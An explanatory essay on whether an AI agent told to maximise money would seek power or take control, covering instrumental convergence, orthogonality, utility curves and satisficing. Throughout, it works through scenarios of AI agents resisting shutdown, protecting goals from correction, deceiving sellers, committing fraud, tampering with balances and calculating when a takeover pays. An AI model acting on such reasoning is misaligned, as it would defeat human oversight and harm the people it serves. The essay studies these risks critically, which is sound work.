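# Pivotal acts and the danger of AI agents that maximise money

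## Goals, maximisers and power

Some AI safety researchers argue that an AI agent whose goal is to make as much money as possible would have reason to seek control over people and institutions, even if nobody told it to. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions, usually over many steps. The argument is one case of a broader claim, called instrumental convergence, that agents with very different goals will share some intermediate ones, such as survival and acquiring resources. People who take this claim seriously worry most about a takeover, in which an AI system gains control over human affairs and people cannot take it back. The same debate produced the idea of a pivotal act, which is an action that would greatly and lastingly improve humanity's prospects, usually taken with the help of advanced AI.

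Suppose a company can give an AI agent with a bank account and internet access one of two instructions. If it is told to "earn a million dollars this year", the agent has reason to find a plan that will probably work, carry it out and stop, because earning more adds nothing. If it is told to "earn as much as you can", it has no such stopping point. Ten million dollars is better than one million, and anything that raises future income, such as a larger credit line or a friendlier regulator, is worth having as long as it brings in more than it costs. Most of the dispute is about how much follows from this difference, and the answer depends on distinctions that everyday talk about goals tends to blur.

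### Goals and utility functions

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to a final goal. Money is instrumental for most people, but it is a final goal for an agent that has fully taken on the instruction to earn as much as it can. For that agent, the credit line is an instrumental goal. Here, saying that an agent "wants" an outcome means that its choices favour that outcome, and implies nothing about feelings.

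Making a million dollars is a bounded goal, which an agent can fully achieve, whereas making as much money as possible is an unbounded goal, because the agent can always make more.

Researchers usually describe an agent's goals with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. Since the agent rarely knows which outcome it will get, it weighs each number by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results. The total is the plan's expected utility. Say the agent can choose a safe plan that is certain to earn $1 million, or a risky one with an even chance of $3 million or nothing. If utility is simply the number of millions earned, then:

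Safe plan: 1 × 1 = 1

Risky plan: (0.5 × 3) + (0.5 × 0) = 1.5

A maximiser picks the option with the highest expected utility, so this one chooses the risky plan. If its utility function instead counted any outcome of a million or more as 1 and anything less as 0, the safe plan's expected utility would still be 1, but the risky plan's would fall to 0.5, and the same agent would choose the safe plan.

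Both versions are maximisers. A satisficer instead accepts any option that is good enough by a fixed standard. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, trace the idea to the economist Herbert Simon, who in 1955 described agents that do not optimise but search for an option that meets an "aspiration level". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon wanted a theory of choice that fits the information and computing capacity real organisms have. The idea is attractive in AI safety because a satisficer might have no reason to seek a better option once it meets its standard. If its standard is a 95% chance of earning the million, it can take the first plan that reaches 95%. A maximiser with the same bounded goal would still prefer a 99.9% chance to a 99% chance, so giving an agent a bounded goal does not turn it into a satisficer.

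### Limits on amount, time and means

The goal "Earn a million dollars this year" limits the amount of money and the time, but not the means. An agent that took it literally would be free to bribe an official or break into a bank's computers.

An unbounded goal remains unbounded when it has a deadline. An agent that must earn as much as it can by 31 December still wants every dollar it can get by then. The deadline does change which investments pay off. Winning influence over a legislature might take ten years to bring in any money, so an agent whose goal covers only this year's income has no reason to start. But the agent does not necessarily switch off at the deadline. *Task goal*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of an enchanted broomstick that has to fill a cauldron by 1pm. The deadline alone does not stop the broomstick from flooding the workshop beforehand or doing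 enormous damage afterwards.

Telling an AI agent to do something "as soon as possible" gives it another quantity to maximise rather than a time limit. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system whose job is to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, it has given tumours to every living person, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. The system had a bounded goal, but its instruction set no limit on the means. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes and disputes this example.

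Limits on means rule out some actions even if they would work well, such as breaking the law, spending more than $10,000, or signing a contract without asking first. These limits can also be part of the goal itself. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that an agent's objectives can specify which ways of gaining power are acceptable. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro was much more pessimistic. In a short 2008 conference talk (*AGI-08 Talk*, 2009), he argued that an intelligent system would treat barriers to changing its own code as problems to solve, and that even a built-in revulsion against changing it would only lead the system to build other agents to make the changes. This is a serious objection to a narrowly worded rule, but it is less serious if the agent also cares about the rule's purpose. Such an agent may be hard to build.

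### Power and the goals that agents share

In this debate, power is the ability to bring about many different outcomes through resources, access or influence. Money, passwords and a loyal workforce are all forms of power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also counts survival, information and better reasoning, since each helps an agent pursue whatever goal it has.

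Carlsmith writes that power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition". If power means whatever helps with most goals, this part of the argument is very hard to dispute, but it also establishes fairly little. An agent that wants to cure malaria has reason to seek power in this sense, and so does a charity. The worrying claim is that an agent would take a great deal of power from people.

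The standard statements of instrumental convergence come from two writers. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain drives, by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His talk used a chess-playing robot to make the point. A robot that is switched off plays no more chess, so it will resist being switched off, and it will take computing power from others because more computing power means better chess. The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the claim more carefully. According to Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, some instrumental goals raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five:

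- Self-preservation: an agent that still exists next year can still work on its goal next year.
- Goal-content integrity, or keeping its final goals unchanged: a future version with different goals would stop working on the present ones.
- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning and information lead to better decisions.
- Technological perfection: better tools turn the same inputs into more of what the agent wants.
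- Resource acquisition: matter, energy, space and time are useful for nearly any project.

Omohundro's similar list includes self-protection, self-improvement, protection of the utility function, and the acquisition and efficient use of resources. He adds that systems will model their own operation, make their goals explicit as utility functions and try to act as rational economic agents. They will also protect their internal measure of success from corruption, because otherwise the chess robot could increase the counter that records its wins without playing chess.

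Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that people file tax returns to avoid trouble, without any drive to do so. He also attaches conditions that popular versions of the argument tend to omit. The benefits of better technology have to outweigh the resources needed to develop it. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own. An agent that cannot acquire resources easily, or that faces rivals of similar strength, may gain too little from expansion to justify the effort. His most dramatic conclusions concern a superintelligence with no serious opposition, which is a very different case from an agent running an online shop.

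Thorstad distinguishes three claims that the usual statements conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would in fact pursue it, and that many would pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe needs the third and strongest claim. He uses himself as an example. Money would help with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's thesis, draws a related distinction between the claim that an AI system could end up with these drives and the claim that it very likely would. It finds strong support in Omohundro's paper for the weaker claim.

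Thorstad's example is good, but it depends on his having other values that outweigh the money. An agent that cares only about money has no such values. Whether anyone would end up building an agent like that is a separate question that depends partly on how intelligence and goals are related.

### Whether intelligence brings good goals with it

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on a beach. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and leaves open whether an agent with an absurd goal would be irrational in some richer sense. A very intelligent agent could therefore, in principle, care only about money. It could understand every argument against hoarding money, and predict exactly how people would react to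 the hoarding, while its own aim stayed the same.

The thesis is about which minds are possible, and Bostrom says that a possible combination of intelligence and goals need not be easy to build. He also allows for exceptions, since a very simple mind may have no room for complicated goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that a complete separation of intelligence and values is highly unrealistic. In living things, perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve survival, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This seems right about organisms, and Bostrom would largely agree, since he expects an alien that evolved to care about things like food, injury and offspring. But he argues that an artificial mind need not have that history.

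The way developers train current systems poses more of a problem for the thesis. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including moral argument. When Thorstad put Russell's cancer case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, it refused to infect anyone and gave sensible moral reasons. An answer in a chat is weak evidence of what a model would do with tools and a long task, and a model can understand a moral reason without acting on it. Still, the exchange counts against the picture of a machine too literal-minded to grasp what its owner meant. The larger argument needs only a fairly modest claim from orthogonality. As Tarsney explains it, training a very capable agent does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare.

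### Whether AI systems are maximisers at all

Much of this reasoning is simplest when applied to a maximiser, but capable AI systems may not be maximisers. Omohundro expects them to be, because other agents can exploit anything else. He imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person will drive in circles, wasting time and energy, and a trader could charge them a fee at every step. Economists have proved that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it maximised expected utility. Omohundro concludes that self-improving systems will remove their inconsistencies and become maximisers.

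Tarsney is sceptical of this kind of argument, and Thorstad, citing the philosopher Adam Bales, warns that the model of AI agents as maximisers may not be obvious. One problem is that the known exploitation arguments cover only three of the theorem's four conditions. The fourth, continuity, is roughly the condition that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, a good enough chance of A is worth a small risk of C. An agent that violates it may pay a penny to avoid even the tiniest risk of C, which is odd but not a guaranteed loss.

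There are practical doubts too. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce the circular preferences in Omohundro's example, yet companies survive in competitive markets. To exploit an inconsistency, somebody has to know about it and be able to trade on it. Removing every inconsistency also takes computation that the agent could use for something more useful. Bostrom concedes that an agent loses little by having some incoherent beliefs if it does not expect to meet a cunning bookmaker.

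The exploitation argument also proves less than it seems to. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that gives a high value to exactly the actions the agent took. We therefore can't infer anything about an agent's behaviour from the fact that it maximises expected utility unless we also know something about what it values. The argument still supports the weaker claim that competition and development will push AI systems towards consistency in the situations they meet often, particularly where others would profit from their mistakes. That push is plausibly strongest for an agent that trades for money.

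### What different kinds of evidence can show

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) judged the conceptual argument for power-seeking strong and the empirical evidence weak, because some of it came from toy environments. Researchers now have more evidence, but the various kinds bear on different questions.

A thought experiment can show that a danger is coherent and which assumptions produce it, but not how likely those assumptions are to hold. A theorem proves what follows from its premises, which can be narrow. Tarsney points out that the existing results on power-seeking assume particular kinds of goals and environments. Controlled experiments can show how a given system behaves under given conditions and, if researchers change only the instruction, whether the instruction made the difference. But researchers choose the system's options, and a system that lies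 in a simulated market may behave differently in a real one.

Chess engines and many pricing programs are narrow optimisers, which work within one domain and neither model nor act on the world outside it. They can show what strong optimisation does by itself, including harm that needs no plan to gain power. Unlike Omohundro's imaginary robot, a chess engine has no representation of its off switch, so the fact that it doesn't resist being switched off is poor evidence about agents that do have one. Businesses have also begun to use language-model agents, which are language models given a goal and tools to act over many steps. These uses are the closest match to the original worry because they involve real money and real customers. But they are not controlled experiments, and an agent that behaves well under close supervision, with little power within reach, may not have faced the choice of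 whether to seek power.

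## The thought experiment of an agent told to maximise money

In this thought experiment, an AI agent cares only about earning as much money as it can. It runs a profitable business, plans years ahead, and knows that people can switch it off. Nobody has told it to seek power. The argument that it would try to take control anyway has five steps, and each depends on disputable premises.

1. More money is always better for the agent. This requires an unbounded goal and no other goal that competes with it.
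2. Money buys computing power, labour and influence, which earn more money. The premise is that these investments keep paying off, and that the agent's plans reach far enough ahead for it to collect.
3. Shutdown, the law and rivals limit how much the agent can earn. The agent has to know about these limits, and they have to cost it a substantial amount.
4. Control over the people and institutions behind these limits is therefore worth money to the agent. This assumes that taking control would not destroy the value of the money.
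5. An agent that is capable enough takes control if it expects to gain by doing so. For this, a takeover has to be within its reach, it has to choose by expected utility, and nothing in its goal can rule out the means.

The first four steps are fairly easy to accept, but they prove little. A bakery would also earn more if it could get rid of its competitors and taxes, but bakers don't try to seize power. Most of the disagreement is about whether a very capable AI agent would be in a different position from the baker.

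### Why people who want money don't try to rule the world

In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that controlling the world would help with almost any aim, including getting rich. Yet he knows many people who want to make a lot of money, and none of them is trying to take over the world first. He says this is because a human in a world of other humans has no realistic way to do it, and because some people would refuse even if they could, since it would feel wrong.

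Karnofsky expects neither reason to hold for powerful enough AI systems. He thinks that large numbers of them, working throughout the economy, could defeat humanity even if each was only about as capable as a very capable person. He also doubts that developers can reliably train AI systems to have ethical restraint. Developers can penalise only the power grabs they notice, so an AI system might learn to avoid getting caught rather than to avoid seizing power. His conclusion assumes that companies race ahead using trial-and-error training and take no specific measures against the problem.

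In one of Karnofsky's examples, a user asks an AI assistant with a web browser and a bank account to buy a great television at a great price. The assistant might get a better deal by deceiving the seller or exploiting a security flaw. It could do either without malice, because both are moves towards its goal, as a sacrifice is for a chess program. Karnofsky concedes that an AI company would probably notice and stop such behaviour, but he worries about the behaviour it fails to detect.

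He also admits exceptions. Controlling the world does not help an agent whose aim is to sit in a chair for five minutes, or to win the world chess championship "fair and square". But he suspects that development would weed out modest aims. Suppose an AI system secretly wants to double its computing power, and does good work until it gets the chance. Once it succeeds, it has no reason to keep working well, so its developers modify or replace it. After many such rounds, the systems still in use would tend to have aims that are much harder to satisfy. This argument is speculative, and Karnofsky says he finds it less convincing than the rest of his case. The thought experiment doesn't depend on it, because the money-maximising agent's owner gives it an aim it can never fully satisfy.

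How much the agent loses from the threat of shutdown depends on its patience. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an agent that earns a fixed reward, r, in every period and faces a fixed chance of shutdown. The agent can pay a one-time cost, C, to remove that chance for good. Its patience is a number called the discount factor. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 values next period's reward at 99% of this period's. If the chance of shutdown is 1% per period, the two options are worth:

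Staying under human control: r ÷ (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50r

Taking control: (0.99r ÷ 0.01) − C = 99r − C

Taking control therefore pays if it costs less than about 49 periods' earnings. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are about 9.2r without a takeover and 9r − C with one. That agent would not take control even if doing so cost nothing, because it would lose a period's earnings during the takeover. So a small risk of shutdown can give a patient agent a strong reason to take control, even though an impatient agent may have no reason to. But Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which leaves out the risk of failure, the most obvious reason for an agent to hesitate.

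### A takeover that might fail

Suppose the agent can either earn $1 billion for certain from lawful business or attempt a takeover. With probability p, the takeover succeeds and yields $100 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy. If it fails, the agent is left with $1. The figures are arbitrary, but they help show which assumptions matter.

If utility is linear in money, every dollar is worth as much to the agent as the last one. The expected utilities are:

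Lawful business: 1 billion

Takeover: (p × 100 trillion) + ((1 − p) × 1)

The takeover has the higher expected return when p exceeds about 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. So this agent would attempt a takeover even if it expected to fail 9,999 times out of 10,000.

Now suppose that every tenfold increase in money is worth the same to the agent, so that going from $1 million to $10 million is as good as going from $1 billion to $10 billion. Utility is then logarithmic. For round sums like these, it equals the number of zeros, so it is 0 for $1, 9 for $1 billion and 14 for $100 trillion.

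Lawful business: 9

Takeover: (p × 14) + ((1 − p) × 0) = 14p

This agent attempts the takeover only if p exceeds 9/14, or about 64%.

Both agents have an unbounded goal, but they behave very differently because extra money loses value quickly for one and not at all for the other. (An agent whose goal stopped at $1 billion would have nothing to gain from the takeover.) This is a problem for the simple version of the argument, which goes straight from "more is always better" to "it will take over". Developers can also overlook this difference. The instruction "earn as much as you can" doesn't specify how the agent should weigh a tiny chance of a vast fortune, but a developer who sets an agent's reward equal to its profit has chosen the linear version, in which every extra dollar counts equally, perhaps without thinking about it. Training may or may not give the agent that goal.

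*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) uses the same contrast to examine how much people would have to offer an AI system for its cooperation. If the system's utility is linear in resources and it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, they would have to offer it more than half the universe. In the example above, a linear agent with a 50% chance of success would turn down any lawful income below about $50 trillion, while the logarithmic agent would accept anything over $10 million.

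The logarithmic agent's caution is fragile, however. The table gives the chance of success above which the takeover pays under three sets of assumptions.

| Assumptions | Linear utility | Logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.001% | 64% |
| Lawful business yields $1 trillion instead of $1 billion | 1% | 86% |
| The agent also has $1 billion that nobody can seize | 0.001% | 6% |

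The hidden billion means that a failed takeover only halves what the agent would otherwise have had, instead of ruining it, so the agent will attempt a takeover with just a 6% chance of success. An owner who relies on the agent's caution therefore needs to know how much it has put aside. Better lawful prospects make the agent less willing to attempt a takeover, since they give it more to lose.

*Risk-Averse AIs* also makes the more general point that if an agent's utility has no upper limit, some prize is large enough to tempt it, however small its chance of success. This is true of the logarithmic agent, but at a 1% chance of success, the prize in dollars would have to be more than a 1 followed by 900 zeros. No real economy could offer that, so the general point matters much less for this agent than for the linear one.

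Neither kind of agent is safe in a wider sense. Suppose it could commit a fraud that yields $2 billion with 99% probability and leaves it with $1 if someone catches it. The linear agent compares $1.98 billion with $1 billion, the logarithmic agent compares 9.2 with 9, and both commit the fraud. Making an agent more cautious can even make small crimes more attractive. *Risk-Averse AIs* describes an AI system that can steal $10 with 99% confidence or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. If the system is too risk-averse, it steals the $10.

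### Whether a takeover is good business

The writer Jason Crawford (2023) accepts that AI systems can have goals and will sometimes cheat to reach them, but he doubts that cheating leads to conquest. He jokes that, on the power-seeking argument, anyone who wants an apple pie must first become dictator of the universe. He observes that people who misuse a position of trust mostly do things like taking bribes or over-billing clients.

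Crawford's main objection is that an ordinary goal becomes dangerous only if something pushes the agent to optimise to an extreme, and customers have no reason to pay for that. A robot that builds fortresses to protect its trips to fetch coffee offers a terrible return on investment. Even a real paperclip company would avoid flooding the market with paperclips, because it would be trying to make a profit. He expects people to build AI systems that understand this.

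This is a good objection to the paperclip story, but it works less well against an agent that maximises money. Such an agent understands return on investment perfectly and will not build a fortress that costs more than it saves. For the same reason, it will attempt a takeover if it expects to make more money that way, and in the example above a successful takeover brings in 100,000 times as much as lawful business. A low chance of success or a high cost should deter it, but nobody knows what those would be for a future AI agent. Tarsney notes that well-founded assumptions about the costs and risks of seeking power over humanity are still needed.

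Crawford also discusses an experiment in which OpenAI researchers trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. After tens of millions of games, the hiders had learned to lock the boxes and ramps in place so that the seekers couldn't use them. Joseph Carlsmith took this as evidence that agents discover that acquiring resources is useful. Crawford points out that competition forced the hiders to lock the ramps, since they left them alone until the seekers had learned to use them to climb over walls. He is right that the experiment is weak evidence about a robot fetching coffee. An agent told to make money, however, has rivals who want the same customers and supplies, so its situation is closer to the game.

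In 2023, Crawford thought power-seeking AI was "no more than a thought experiment". Researchers have since put AI agents in charge of simulated businesses, which at least lets them observe what the agents do when told to maximise money.

### Paperclips and the Riemann hypothesis

The money-maximising agent is a variation on the paperclip maximiser, the most famous thought experiment in AI safety. In the original, a very powerful AI system wants as many paperclips as possible, so it turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclips and paperclip factories. According to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, a LessWrong entry, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky first mentioned the idea on a mailing list. Bostrom described a version of it in 2003.

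People disagree about its lesson. Many readers thought it was about a bad instruction, where someone tells the system to make paperclips and gets far more than they wanted. Yudkowsky has since said he meant that people train the system to pursue some other goal, but it ends up valuing something that looks arbitrary to them. The name "squiggle maximizer" is meant to make this clearer, because nobody would ask a system to make squiggles.

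Money fits the first reading much better than paperclips do. Many companies would like an AI agent that earns as much as possible, and some would instruct it to do so, whereas no company wants unlimited paperclips. The second reading also applies to money. An agent trained to make money might end up pursuing something that only accompanied making money during training, such as a rising figure on a screen.

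The two goals also have different consequences for people. A paperclip maximiser has a direct use for any matter it can reach, including human bodies, and it doesn't need customers. A money-maximiser gains nothing from people's atoms as such, but may gain a lot from their work and spending.

Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI laboratory, proposed an example with no physical product. An AI system told to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about a function connected with the prime numbers, might take over the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. In the LessWrong entry's version, the system turns all available matter into "computronium", the most efficient possible computer hardware. The example is useful because the goal is innocent and, as in Russell's cancer case, bounded, and the danger comes from how the system pursues it.

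The problem has now been solved without converting the planet into computers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines long and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several proof-checkers had accepted it.

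That doesn't refute Minsky's example, because Claude was working with a mathematician and was not an agent that cared only about the proof. But the example was persuasive partly because the problem seemed as if it might need almost unlimited computing power, and it didn't. An agent with a difficult but achievable task may find that ordinary methods are good enough, whereas an agent that maximises money never finishes its task.

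### Whether money is worth anything without other people

One objection applies to the money version but not to the paperclip version. A dollar is useful because someone will provide goods or work in exchange for it. An agent that killed everyone, or wrecked the economy while seizing it, would have many dollars but nothing to buy with them. On this view, an agent that understood money would protect the human economy.

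How reassuring this is depends on what the agent is maximising. If its goal is the number in its account, it doesn't need an economy. It can break into the bank's computers and add some zeros, or replace the bank with a program that displays whatever balance it likes. This might be harmless, since an agent that cared only about reaching the highest number its software could display would soon be finished. But it would still have a reason to stop anyone from correcting the number. According to the blog Slate Star Codex, people with electrodes in certain areas of the brain will press a stimulation button thousands of times an hour and fight desperately to keep it. A human brain is a loose analogy for an AI agent, but even without the analogy, the agent would need to protect a fake balance at least as much as a real one, because the owner has a good reason to fix it.

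Developers might try to exploit this by making an agent care about points they control instead of real money, which would cost them little. *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that this might not work because the agent might care about something else as well as points. If it still wanted unlimited paperclips, caution about points would not make it cautious about seizing the resources to make them.

The objection is stronger if the agent wants real purchasing power. It then needs mines, farms, factories and people or machines to run them, and a war that destroyed these would destroy much of what it stood to gain. Suppose the takeover in the worked example did so much damage that success brought in only $100 billion instead of $100 trillion. The linear agent would then need a 1% chance of success instead of 0.001%, and the logarithmic agent would need about 82% instead of 64%. Takeover becomes less attractive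 to both, but the linear agent would still accept an almost 99% chance of failure.

An agent could also take over without a war. If its goal depends on a productive economy, it has a reason to keep people working, buying and selling. It has much less reason to let them keep control of the courts, the central bank or its own off switch. Many rulers have grown rich from populations who had no say in government. If machines could eventually do the work, the agent could own the factories and their output, and would not need to buy anything from anyone. Whether that still counted as making money would depend on whether its goal included wealth that never passes through a market.

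A money-maximiser's need for an economy is a fairly good reason to think it would not exterminate its customers, at least while it depends on them, but a poor reason to think it would not try to rule them.

### Companies that already maximise profit

Profit-seeking companies look like a real-world test of the thought experiment. They have more resources than any individual, yet they haven't taken over the world. Kuipers (2012) argued that corporations are already artificial agents living alongside humans, and that getting them to behave responsibly matters more than addressing the very small risk of a robot takeover.

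The science fiction writer Ted Chiang begins *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, with Elon Musk's example of an AI system that picks strawberries and ends up covering the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang thinks this system behaves like a technology start-up, which tries to grow exponentially, destroy its competitors and achieve a monopoly. He argues that people in Silicon Valley imagine superintelligence as "no-holds-barred capitalism" because that is the behaviour they know. In his view, their fear is probably sincere, but it reflects how they think rather than what AI is like.

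Chiang also asks why an AI system clever enough to solve problems no human can solve would never stop to ask whether its plan was a good idea. He argues that corporations also lack this capacity, which he calls insight, because the market doesn't reward the people in charge for using theirs. But if Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, the AI system could question its plan and still conclude that more strawberries were a good idea.

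Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex, answered Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). Alexander agrees that companies and a superintelligent AI system would both pursue a goal while ignoring most of what people care about. Facebook's employees know that people value their friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on this. But he argues that this similarity doesn't make the AI danger imaginary, just as the similarity between fusion power plants and stars doesn't mean the plants can never exist. He also points out that the worry began with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who were not Silicon Valley executives. This seems a fair reply to Chiang's explanation of why people worry about AI, though it doesn't answer his criticism of companies.

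Yudkowsky answers this comparison in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* by arguing that companies are not superintelligent. They are far better than any individual at work that many people can share, such as designing an airliner, but not much better at work that one person has to think through alone. In 2010, for example, a company the size of Microsoft could have entered its best Go player in a match against the world champion, but that player would have lost. Companies also think no faster than their employees, and their strategy is often worse than what their cleverest employee could have devised.

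Yudkowsky also describes what restrains companies, which is more relevant to the money-maximising agent than how clever companies are. The law punishes managers personally, so an executive may turn down a profitable crime for fear of prison. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the profit would go largely to shareholders, while the people who arranged it would risk prison. Competitors, governments and trading partners are also run by humans, who are as clever as the company's own staff and can react as quickly. The staff also have lives outside the company, and even at tobacco companies, which Yudkowsky thinks have sometimes behaved psychopathically, they would object to a plan that killed them.

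The behaviour of companies therefore gives some support to the early steps of the argument. Companies reinvest their profits, lobby governments and buy competitors, even though nobody gave them power as a final goal. They stop well short of a takeover, but the reasons may not apply to an AI agent. Nobody can imprison the agent, although a court can punish its owner and the owner can switch it off. Rivals would hold the agent back as much as they do a company, until it became much faster or more capable than they were. Other AI agents might keep it in check, but Karnofsky would not count on that, because the agents might find it easier to make deals with each other than with people.

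Human staff are the restraint that a company could lose soonest. Idiolect's *Capitalism is the machine* (2024) quotes a 2023 passage in which Chiang wrote that the real doomsday scenario is "A.I.-supercharged corporations" destroying the environment and the working class for the sake of shareholder value. He meant this as an alternative to the paperclip story, but the two fit together rather well. If a company replaced its employees with copies of a single money-maximising agent, it would keep its bank accounts, lawyers and political contacts but lose the staff who might refuse an order or call the police.

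## Whether a limited goal removes the danger

The money-maximising agent is dangerous partly because its goal has no stopping point. The owner could instead tell it to earn $1 billion and stop. This would reduce the danger a good deal, but the agent could still have a reason to take control: to make sure it reaches $1 billion.

### The argument from certainty

Suppose an agent cares only about getting its owner a sandwich. Walking to a shop is much easier than conquering the planet, but the shop might be closed, a thief might take the sandwich, or it might go off before lunch. An agent that controlled the shop, the street and the police could prevent more of these mishaps. If the ordinary plan works 99% of the time, removing one threat might raise that to 99.9%, and removing another to 99.99%. Each step adds less than the last, but a maximiser with no other goal will take even a tiny gain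 if it gives up nothing to get it.

*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, explains his best-known example, an AI system whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Even after it has apparently finished, the system can never be completely certain that it has made ten, since it may have miscounted or its memory may be faulty. Because checking again always has some value to it and stopping has none, it keeps recounting and gathers more and more resources to do so.

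Yudkowsky's example of a limited goal is putting a strawberry on a plate. In the demanding version, an AI system has to produce two strawberries that are identical down to their cells, put them on a plate, and then do nothing else. The system must be very capable to make the copies, and it must also stop when it has finished. Critics object that a system that cared about people would fail this test too, because nearly two people die every second and it would want to help them.

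People put strawberries on plates every day without seizing farms, perhaps because they are too weak to seize them or because they have human values. But they also have other things to do, and recounting strawberries takes time away from those. An agent with several goals would face the same trade-off, which is a reason to doubt that real agents would behave like Bostrom's. This reason isn't conclusive, because an agent that wanted a genuine Vermeer and a genuine Stradivarius could keep testing both for forgery forever.

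The weakest part of the certainty argument is the assumption that removing a threat carries no risk. An agent that tries to seize the street may be shut down, and then nobody gets a sandwich. A maximiser takes that risk into account too, so it will remove a threat only if doing so lowers the overall risk of failure. After a few thousand recounts, the chance of a miscount is far smaller than the chance that a takeover would fail.

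That comparison protects people only if the agent has something to lose. An agent that must make ten paperclips every year would put next year's paperclips at risk by starting a war. An agent that has finished its only task would risk almost nothing by attempting a takeover, though it would also gain almost nothing.

### A goal capped at $1 billion

Consider again an agent that can either run a lawful business or attempt a takeover worth $100 trillion. This time its utility stops rising at $1 billion, so $100 trillion is worth no more to it than $1 billion. The business has a 99% chance of earning the full amount, the takeover succeeds with probability p, and failure at either leaves the agent with nothing. Measured in billions, the expected utilities are:

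Lawful business: (0.99 × 1) + (0.01 × 0) = 0.99

Takeover: (p × 1) + ((1 − p) × 0) = p

The capped agent prefers the takeover only if p exceeds 99%, whereas the uncapped agent with linear utility accepted odds of about 1 in 100,000. The cap therefore restrains the agent strongly while takeovers remain risky, but much less when the agent is almost sure to win. Tarsney, who assumes that every agent's utility is bounded, reaches the compatible conclusion that the usefulness of power predicts an agent's behaviour better when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

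Even an agent that is almost sure a takeover would succeed does better to try its business first, if it can still attempt the takeover after the business fails. If the takeover has a 99.9% chance of success and the business has a 99% chance, an immediate takeover attempt has an expected utility of 0.999, while starting with the business and keeping the takeover in reserve gives 0.99 + (0.01 × 0.999), or 0.99999.

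But if the business fails, any chance of reaching the target is better for the agent than none, so the cap no longer deters it from plans that are unlikely to succeed. An owner therefore has more reason to worry about a capped agent that is about to miss its target than about one that is comfortably on course.

A small downside to takeover can change the result, but only if the agent cares about it. Spending money wouldn't deter the agent, because after spending $10 trillion on a successful takeover it would still have $90 trillion, far more than it has any use for. But suppose the agent slightly dislikes breaking the law, by 0.01 on the same scale. The expected utility of the takeover then falls to p − 0.01, which is at most 0.99 even if success is guaranteed. The table gives the chance of success above which the agent prefers an immediate takeover to the business.

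| Chance that the business succeeds | No cost | Cost of 0.01 | Cost of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | Never | Never |
| 90% | 90% | 91% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | 51% | 55% |

A mild dislike of takeover is enough to deter an agent if its target is easy, but makes little difference if the target is hard. This is a practical reason to give agents targets they can almost certainly reach by ordinary means. It also suggests that the certainty argument is rather fragile, since it depends on an agent that doesn't mind at all how it gains the last fraction of a percent of certainty.

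### Satisficing

A satisficer doesn't try to raise its chance of success by the last fraction of a percent. If its standard is a 95% chance of earning $1 billion, it can choose the lawful business.

The standard needs careful wording, because one based on expected earnings can permit a takeover. Suppose the owner instead asks for expected earnings of at least $900 million. The business qualifies, with expected earnings of $990 million. But so does a takeover with a 1 in 100,000 chance of yielding $100 trillion, because its expected earnings are $1 billion. A satisficer with this standard has no reason to prefer either.

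In a more famous objection, *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that a satisficer able to rewrite its own code can very easily meet its standard by turning itself into a maximiser. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so putting a maximiser in charge gives an expected result that is at least as good. If the task is complicated and the rewriting is simple, becoming a maximiser may be the easier plan.

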